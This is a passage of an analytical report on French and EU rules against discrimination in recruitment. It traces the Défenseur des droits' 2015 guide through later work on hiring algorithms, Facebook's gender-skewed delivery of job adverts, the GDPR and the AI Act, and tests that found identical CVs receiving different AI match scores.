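The CNIL's 2023 guide states the law less categorically than the 2015 guide. The CNIL finds no formal ban on consulting any particular site or network, but the law forbids taking into account information that has no direct link with the job or the candidate's professional abilities. Since a recruiter on a personal network will very likely see such information, the CNIL recommends avoiding these networks on principle, with exceptions only for specific types of job. For example, a graphic designer who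 sends an employer the address of a personal blog has offered it as a sample of work.

The 2015 guide overstated the prohibition on looking candidates up online, but recruiters who followed it would have complied with the CNIL's advice. Recruiters must also tell candidates about such searches. A recruitment firm that saves profiles from a professional network must inform each person, normally within a month. If it views hundreds of profiles but saves only a few, a public notice is enough for the people whose profiles it did not save.

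### Candidates' information and the digital divide

The guide's last recommendations concern candidates. Job boards should show applicants exactly which details an employer will see and where the site stores them, and should regularly remind registered users how long their data will remain and who can view it. The CNIL later set a benchmark of two years from the last contact, within which recruiters should normally delete rejected candidates' CVs kept for future vacancies. The Défenseur des droits' advice to keep hiring records for five years is compatible with this, because those records serve to justify past decisions and recruiters should not search them for new candidates.

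The CNIL also covers a situation that the 2015 guide does not, in which software ranks several thousand applications and the recruiter reads only the top of the list. Because the software alone has rejected the other candidates, the CNIL treats this as a fully automated decision, which the GDPR allows only in narrow circumstances. Candidates must know about it and be able to ask for a person to review their application before the employer completes the hire.

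The guide's one warning about indirect discrimination concerns the digital divide, which makes it hard for some people to apply online. The glossary lists those most affected as older people, the poorest and the least educated, chiefly in jobs that require no more than the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving diploma. The list of prohibited criteria in the 2019 guide includes age and economic vulnerability but not education, so an older candidate shut out by an online-only procedure would have a clearer legal claim than a young one who left school early.

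In Pôle emploi's experiment with anonymous CVs, candidates at first had to enter their CVs in an online form, which the system could anonymise automatically. Some found this difficult and needed help from advisers, which slowed the process. After three months Pôle emploi also accepted ordinary CV files and hired staff to remove the personal details. About four in five vacancies went through this simpler procedure. A structured form makes it easier to anonymise CVs consistently, but it is harder to use for the candidates the guide is most meant to protect.

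The guide relies on employment intermediaries to help candidates with online recruitment. They should encourage candidates to use specialised job boards, help them do so, and teach them to manage what employers can find about them online. They should also warn candidates to keep their profiles and attachments consistent, since a detail left out of one may appear in the other. This depends on advisers having time for each person. The guide does not ask employers to keep a paper or in-person route open, and its support for traceable hiring in low-skilled jobs encourages putting more of the process online.

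## From the 2015 guide to the work on algorithms

The Défenseur des droits has cited the 2015 guide several times in its work on algorithms. A footnote in *Algorithms* (2020), the English version of a declaration it issued with the CNIL, lists the guide among the works in which the two authorities had already voiced concern about the effect of algorithmic systems on fundamental rights. The Défenseur des droits listed it again in a document on a seminar about algorithmic bias that it held with the CNIL in May 2020. *Lutter contre les discriminations* (2024), a booklet of the institution's recommendations, cites the guide when it extends the duties of transparency and traceability to digital tools.

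The 2024 citation is accurate, because the guide called for transparent and traceable hiring. The 2020 citation is generous, because the guide's warnings were about how recruiters could use filters, keywords and comment boxes, and software that learns to rank people poses a different problem.

### What the institution later said about hiring

According to the declaration, women are less well represented in employment data, tend to work in certain sectors, and hold lower positions with lower pay. A program that learns from this data may infer that women are less productive. Using the program to recruit will repeat the bias and may make it worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas former employees of the Alsatian start-up allege deliberate exclusion.

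The two authorities also explained how neutral data can stand in for a prohibited criterion. Their example from outside hiring was Target, an American retailer, which built a model to identify pregnant customers from their purchases of 25 products. None of those products is a prohibited criterion, but together they revealed pregnancy, which an employer may not ask about. In an earlier decision on Parcoursup, the national platform for university applications, the Défenseur des droits made a similar point about university algorithms that took account of an applicant's school. Because housing and schooling are heavily segregated, especially around Paris, the school can be a proxy for origin.

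Some of the recommendations build on the guide's. The guide had warned about users' liability, and the declaration added that organisations could not use ignorance, technical incompetence or an opaque system as an excuse. It again recommended training, this time for the engineers who design algorithms as well as the organisations that buy them.

The larger change was in measurement. The 2015 guide had not asked employers to compare results between groups, but the declaration called for an assessment of discriminatory effects before an organisation deploys an algorithm, and regular monitoring afterwards, as medicines are monitored for side effects. It also proposed giving third parties access to the criteria an algorithm uses, because rejected people often cannot tell that they belong to a group the system disadvantages.

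The institution already had the means to ask for this, because in 2012 it had published a guide with the CNIL on measuring equality of opportunity. The 2024 booklet still recommends that guide to employers for internal checks, including checks for discrimination based on origin.

The 2024 fact sheet on algorithms and AI adds little about hiring. It repeats the explanation of biased data and proxies and the call for training, and sets out the institution's positions on the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation. The previous fact sheet is more useful to a recruiter because it adds that a third party must be able to follow the record of a decision.

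That sheet also repeats the guide's overstatement about opacity, although its own endnote quotes the condition in *Danfoss* that the guide omitted. It describes *Meister* correctly when discussing refusals to hire.

The Défenseur des droits' longer report of October 2024, *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics*, deals with public services. These 2024 texts contain less practical advice for employers on hiring than the guides of 2015 and 2019.

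### A ranking tool with no field for sex

An invented example shows why the change matters. A company receives 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and buys a tool that ranks them. The tool has no field for sex. It was trained on the files of people the company had hired and promoted, few of whom had interrupted their careers, so it gives a much lower score to anyone with a gap of a year or more. The company shortlists the 64 highest-scoring candidates.

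| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 80 | 48 |
| – shortlisted | 40 | 24 |
| Career break | 20 | 52 |
| – shortlisted | 0 | 0 |
| **All applicants** | **100** | **100** |
| **– shortlisted** | **40** | **24** |

Among both men and women, the tool shortlists half of the applicants without a break and none of those with one. But more women have had a break, so a woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is 24%, against 40% for a man.

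None of the guide's software safeguards would catch this. The recruiter typed no forbidden word and used no filter for sex or family situation, so no warning appeared. An auditor who read the search log would find only an instruction to rank the applicants. A list of the tool's inputs might look harmless too, because the tool could infer career breaks from job dates without a field for them.

Comparing outcomes for men and women reveals the gap. If the tool gave both the same chance, a difference this large would arise by luck only once or twice in a hundred such recruitments. Splitting the results by career history, as in the table, then points to the cause. The company must decide whether it can justify the penalty for career breaks. If the job requires up-to-date knowledge of a regulation, the company can test that knowledge directly, so a blanket penalty will be hard to defend. *Intelligence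 artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026) illustrates indirect discrimination with a similar hiring score, which falls for part-time work, family leave, more than a month of carer's leave or low previous pay.

The comparison requires the company to know which applicants are women and to keep that information separate from the data the tool ranks. It also requires enough applicants. If ten men and ten women apply, a shortlist of four men and two women could easily be luck, so a small employer would have to pool several recruitments or ask the supplier for results from many customers.

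In November 2014, while the institution was preparing the guide, the deputy Gilbert Le Bris asked the government what it intended to do about discrimination through big data. Le Bris (2014) argued in *Question écrite n° 67985* that combining the traces people leave online made it possible to discriminate discreetly and get round the law. He noted that the Obama administration had raised the same concern earlier that year. The question received no reply and lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2017.

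Le Bris's question shows that the danger was foreseeable in 2015, but it did not mention hiring, and one deputy's question does not establish that French recruiters were using such tools. By 2020 the Défenseur des droits and the CNIL were describing algorithmic discrimination as a long-standing blind spot in public debate, and the 2015 guide had also overlooked it.

### Facebook's job adverts

In 2025 the Défenseur des droits applied this reasoning to Facebook's system for distributing job adverts. Two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained about the system. They worked with the campaigning organisation Global Witness, according to *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, a story in the human resources publication HCAMag. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) dates the decision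 to 10 October.

The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarises the case as decision 2025-182, without naming the platform. The associations tested the paid advertising service with adverts for several jobs. The platform showed an advert for an early-childhood job to an audience that was 94% women, and one for a pilot's job to an audience that was 85% men.

Employers can often choose the audience for an advert. To rule out that explanation for the skew, Global Witness did not select audiences by sex in similar British tests. The skew came from the platform's "optimisation for ad delivery", the system that decides which users see an advert. Men were 96% of the British audience for mechanics' jobs and 75% for pilots' jobs, while women were 95% of the audience for nursery nurses' jobs and 77% for psychologists' jobs.

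The contrast between adverts is much stronger evidence than any single figure, which might only reflect who uses Facebook. A largely female user base could explain the 94% but not the 85%, so delivery must have depended on the job. The percentages do not show how the system learned this pattern, but it plausibly did so by predicting who would click, based on past behaviour that already differed by gender.

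The Défenseur des droits concluded that the results raised a presumption of indirect discrimination based on sex. Men were less likely to see adverts for mostly female jobs, and women were less likely to see adverts for mostly male ones. Women could suffer a further loss if the mostly male jobs paid better. The Défenseur des droits recommended that the platform take steps to make the distribution of job adverts non-discriminatory within three months.

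Meta, which owns Facebook, told *The Guardian* that it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options, according to HCAMag. The decision does not bind Meta. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order it to act by a deadline and then publish a special report that names it, but only a court can impose a remedy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Dutch complainants' law firm, the institute found that Meta's Irish company was engaging in prohibited indirect discrimination when it showed job adverts to users in the Netherlands.

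The Facebook case shows a gap in the guide's approach to job boards. An advert for a pilot that follows every rule on wording would pass the scan that Pôle emploi used and still reach few women. The employer's records would not show an auditor the problem, because they begin when someone applies and so leave out women who never saw the advert. An employer concerned about this must either ask the platform who saw the advert or buy advertising space where delivery does not depend on a prediction about each user.

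A second decision from 2025 concerns a French platform that recruits people online for small paid tasks such as data entry. The Défenseur des droits investigated it after a tip from the CNIL and found that its recruitment conditions discriminated by nationality, place of residence and the location of workers' bank accounts. A reader of the 2015 guide could have recognised this from the platform's rules. But the institution needed outside researchers to analyse the platform's algorithms. They found an opaque system of certification and ratings that could make workers lose points and therefore income. The institution saw a risk of indirect discrimination against economically vulnerable people.

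### What the GDPR and the AI Act add

EU law now regulates some of these systems directly. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an employer relies on a contract or consent, the candidate can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

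In the invented example, a recruiter who opens only the 64 shortlisted files has let the software reject 136 people, which is a fully automated decision on the CNIL's reading. It is less clear whether the decision is fully automated when the recruiter looks at all 200 files with the scores beside them. The declaration warned against merely symbolic human involvement, and in *Schufa* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a hiring score. But Article 22 regulates how an employer reaches a decision, so a recruiter who considers every file carefully and then penalises career breaks may comply with it and still discriminate.

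The AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of the software more closely. It classes AI systems for recruitment and selection as high-risk, including those that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Lütz sets out the main duties. Suppliers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, ensure that the system keeps records automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. In exceptional cases, if no other data will do, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Anyone affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

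The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It probably excludes a postcode filter that a recruiter sets by hand, so the main protection against such filters is still the ordinary ban on discrimination and the 2015 guide's advice. Lütz also sees possible loopholes in the exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The supplier of a tool that ranks candidates by their personal characteristics should not be able to use these exemptions, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

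The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. *Recrutement et sélection à l'ère de l'IA*, a set of recommendations from Belgium's institute for equality between women and men (IEFH), gives that date. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027, but the vote alone did not change the law. When Lütz described the reform in April, Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states, so employers need to check the final amending text before relying on either date. The discrimination ban and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

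The Défenseur des droits could gain investigative powers that it lacked in 2015. Under Article 77 of the Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is insufficient, request a technical test of the system. Each member state designates the authorities that hold these powers. Lütz names the Défenseur des droits as France's equality body, but that status does not automatically confer the Article 77 powers. He also warns that the reform would reduce those powers.

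The AI Act's rules on impact assessments are weaker than the 2020 declaration's proposal. The Défenseur des droits wanted to consider making assessments compulsory for all algorithmic processing, and in 2023 it supported the European Parliament's proposals for assessments by organisations that use AI. For hiring tools, the final duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights covers only public bodies and private providers of public services, so most private employers are exempt.

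### When identical CVs receive different scores

Even a well-kept record may not explain a score. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, that use AI to rate how well a candidate matches a job. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the group created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV. Each candidate first applied to a different listing, as a real applicant would, and then all ten applied to the same listing. The group repeated the test for a legal officer.

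Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Neither platform explained much about how it scored CVs. The researchers also submitted CVs that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job description, without naming any employers or universities. These scored higher than the human-written CVs, although they left out information a recruiter would expect. Candidates who struggle with digital tools could lose out to people who know how to produce such a CV.

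The tests covered two products and two occupations, and did not compare candidates by sex, origin or any other prohibited criterion. They therefore provide evidence of unreliability, but not of discrimination. An unstable score could be equally unfair to everyone, but it could also hide discrimination, because a candidate's lower score might be due to either bias or chance.

Discrimination is harder to prove if the software scores the same CV differently each time. Sending a second application, which had helped earlier complainants, is then much weaker evidence. A tester would need many pairs of applications to see whether one group consistently did worse, and an association can organise that more easily than a rejected candidate can.

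Moving from an ordinary filter to a ranking tool also changes what records an employer has to keep. A company can rerun a logged filter search on the same files and get the same list, but a ranking tool may produce a different order when it is rerun. The company therefore needs to save the original score and rank of every candidate, including those it rejected, along with the CV and job description as the software received them, the software version, the settings and the shortlist cut-off. It should also record who could override the ranking and whether they did. Before buying a tool, it can submit the same CV several times and reject the product if the scores vary enough to change the shortlist.

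The AI Act requires employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, while the time limit for discrimination claims is five years. An employer that deletes the logs after six months may comply with that minimum and still have no evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination in the third year.
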